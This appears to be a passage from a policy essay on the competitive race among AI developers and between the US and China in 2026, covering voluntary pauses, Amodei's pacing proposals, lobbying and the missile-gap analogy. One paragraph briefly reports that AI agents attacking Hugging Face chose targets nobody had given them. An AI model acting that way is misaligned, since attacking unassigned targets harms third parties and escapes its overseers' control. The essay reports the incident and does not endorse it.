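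Neither company seems to have lost its position because of the pauses of 2026. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, or affected only part of the business, and a halt of a year or more might have very different effects.

### Asking everyone to slow down

If one company's pause mostly benefits its domestic rivals, the obvious remedy is for the companies to pause together. In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the ability to do this. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, several other Anthropic co-founders and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer among the signatories. Leo Gao of OpenAI also signed. Axios quotes him comparing the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and saying that developers must coordinate to slow down for people to survive.

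We would expect the signatories to want to slow down together if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if they thought winning was worth the risk. But a company gives up almost nothing by signing a letter, and it can sincerely want a collective pause while still working as fast as it can. In June, Anthropic had already pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. According to Fudan University's published summary of a similar proposal, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without making the world much safer.

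In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) calls it "a real reversal". Amodei still thought the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause had been premature, because models then couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone. He said he changed course because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had given them.

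He proposed three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together.
3. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with such evaluators. If these evaluators could report freely, they would also partly solve the problem that nobody outside a company can see whether it has paused.

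*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends the decision to compete at all. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that does well out of responsible practices pushes others to copy them. For example, when someone joins Anthropic after turning down another company's job offer, he asks them to tell that company which of Anthropic's practices decided it. After a few such messages, he says, the other company usually becomes much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, and it shows that competition needn't always work against safety. Amodei admits that the approach works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has a way of measuring whether the spread of responsible practices or the acceleration has the larger effect.

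The second essay also gives an unusually clear indication of how much competition holds a developer back. Amodei wants a law that makes every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, which is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

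Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. The heads of two fierce competitors had now publicly called for limits on their own industry. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that each wants superiority whatever the consequences, though established companies can also gain from rules that newcomers find harder to meet.

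Amodei's critics disagree about what is wrong with his position. After Anthropic's temporary slowdown in the summer, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that such steps were a good start, but that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he thinks developers can build AI safely. If he is wrong, premise 2 fails and being first doesn't help.

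Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, challenges the other argument, that authoritarian states must not get there first. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too, and how China would react to the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. Like Katzke and Futerman, he also doubts that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors unimportant. Amodei can answer that a modest lead is worth keeping for deterrence even if it is never decisive, but that would be a much weaker reason to hurry than to stay roughly level with China.

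### Washington and Beijing

Governments have shown less restraint than companies. In September 2026, President Trump refused to slow AI development. He refused again in November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The main American safety measure is an accord in which leading companies promised the White House that they would police themselves.

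AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the government could already require American companies to slow down, and that setting this up would take little time. If so, Washington could end the prisoner's dilemma among its own companies and has chosen not to. It might have held back because it thinks a lead over China would be decisive, because it thinks the danger is small, or because the industry supports the economy, but we can't tell which from the decision alone.

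The US and Chinese governments have nevertheless started to talk. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported in September that the leaders had agreed on a channel for AI safety. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims the leaders reached an agreement, but it gives no terms, and the claim needs better confirmation than one financial news site.

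Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts the new restrictions among the main tests of the two countries' fragile détente. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

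Two governments can talk about accidents while competing over chips. The United States and the Soviet Union installed a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. A channel for reporting incidents lowers the chance that one side mistakes an escaped system for an attack, and it gives officials practice in sharing sensitive information, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. The models of Roussel and colleagues and of RAND suggest that an agreement to hold back would also require both governments to consider the danger serious and be able to check on each other. Neither has publicly accepted inspection of its companies' training runs.

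### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Companies and governments may have helped create the competition that the race account treats as a given. Transformer's investigation of company lobbying traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon made use of this fear. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave the United States behind Chinese competitors.

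Defence contractors had a more direct financial interest in the race. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI, and his company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. Palantir's chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would own AI, and the company won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had called for a trillion-dollar programme to beat China, started an investment fund that buys shares in energy, chips and data centres. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that people can get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

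The idea of an AI race has also been used to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration used it to justify export controls, and the Trump administration used it to argue for deregulation. Anthropic uses it to defend the controls, arguing in an essay about what the world might look like in 2028 that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI, and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage. Since the same idea has been used to support both stricter and looser rules, it probably isn't the reason governments choose one over the other.

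The rivalry can be real even if some people profit from promoting it. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. It also discloses that its own main funder, a foundation worried about catastrophic risks, paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss a claim, we would have to dismiss many of the critics too. Evidence that the lobbyists didn't produce is a better way to judge the claim. Several independent tests put China's companies only months behind, which makes them serious competitors.

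The Chinese government's aims are much less clear. The 2017 plan is evidence that it wants to be among the leaders, but not that it wants to build superintelligence first or expects a decisive advantage from doing so. The main targets in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption, with AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government that thought everything depended on one invention would be unlikely to give such prominence to factories, schools and hospitals. On the other hand, governments don't publish their most sensitive military plans, and Xi gave up nothing by making his remarks about human control. American policy may also be changing Chinese aims, since a country that can't rely on buying foreign chips has a strong reason to make its own, whatever it intended before.

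The "missile gap" of about 1960 shows how much damage a mistake about a rival can do. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted of mass-producing long-range missiles. American intelligence officials predicted early in 1960 that the Soviets would have well over a hundred ready to fire by the middle of 1961. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the gap. In fact, the United States was ahead. By September 1961, after satellite photographs came in, the official estimate had fallen to 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, and the true number was probably four.

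The rivalry and Soviet hostility were real, but the supposed Soviet lead in missiles did not exist. By the time officials knew this, large American missile programmes were under way, and the Kennedy administration went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country wouldn't have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans, and that each side's build-up had driven the other's. By about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more long-range missiles than the United States, partly because of the American build-up.

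The comparison with AI is imperfect because anyone can test the models Chinese companies release, whereas nobody in Washington could count Soviet missiles in 1959. A mistake now is more likely to be about intentions. Tests put Chinese models a few months behind, which shows how well Chinese developers can follow but not whether China's government would keep pursuing superintelligence if American companies slowed down.
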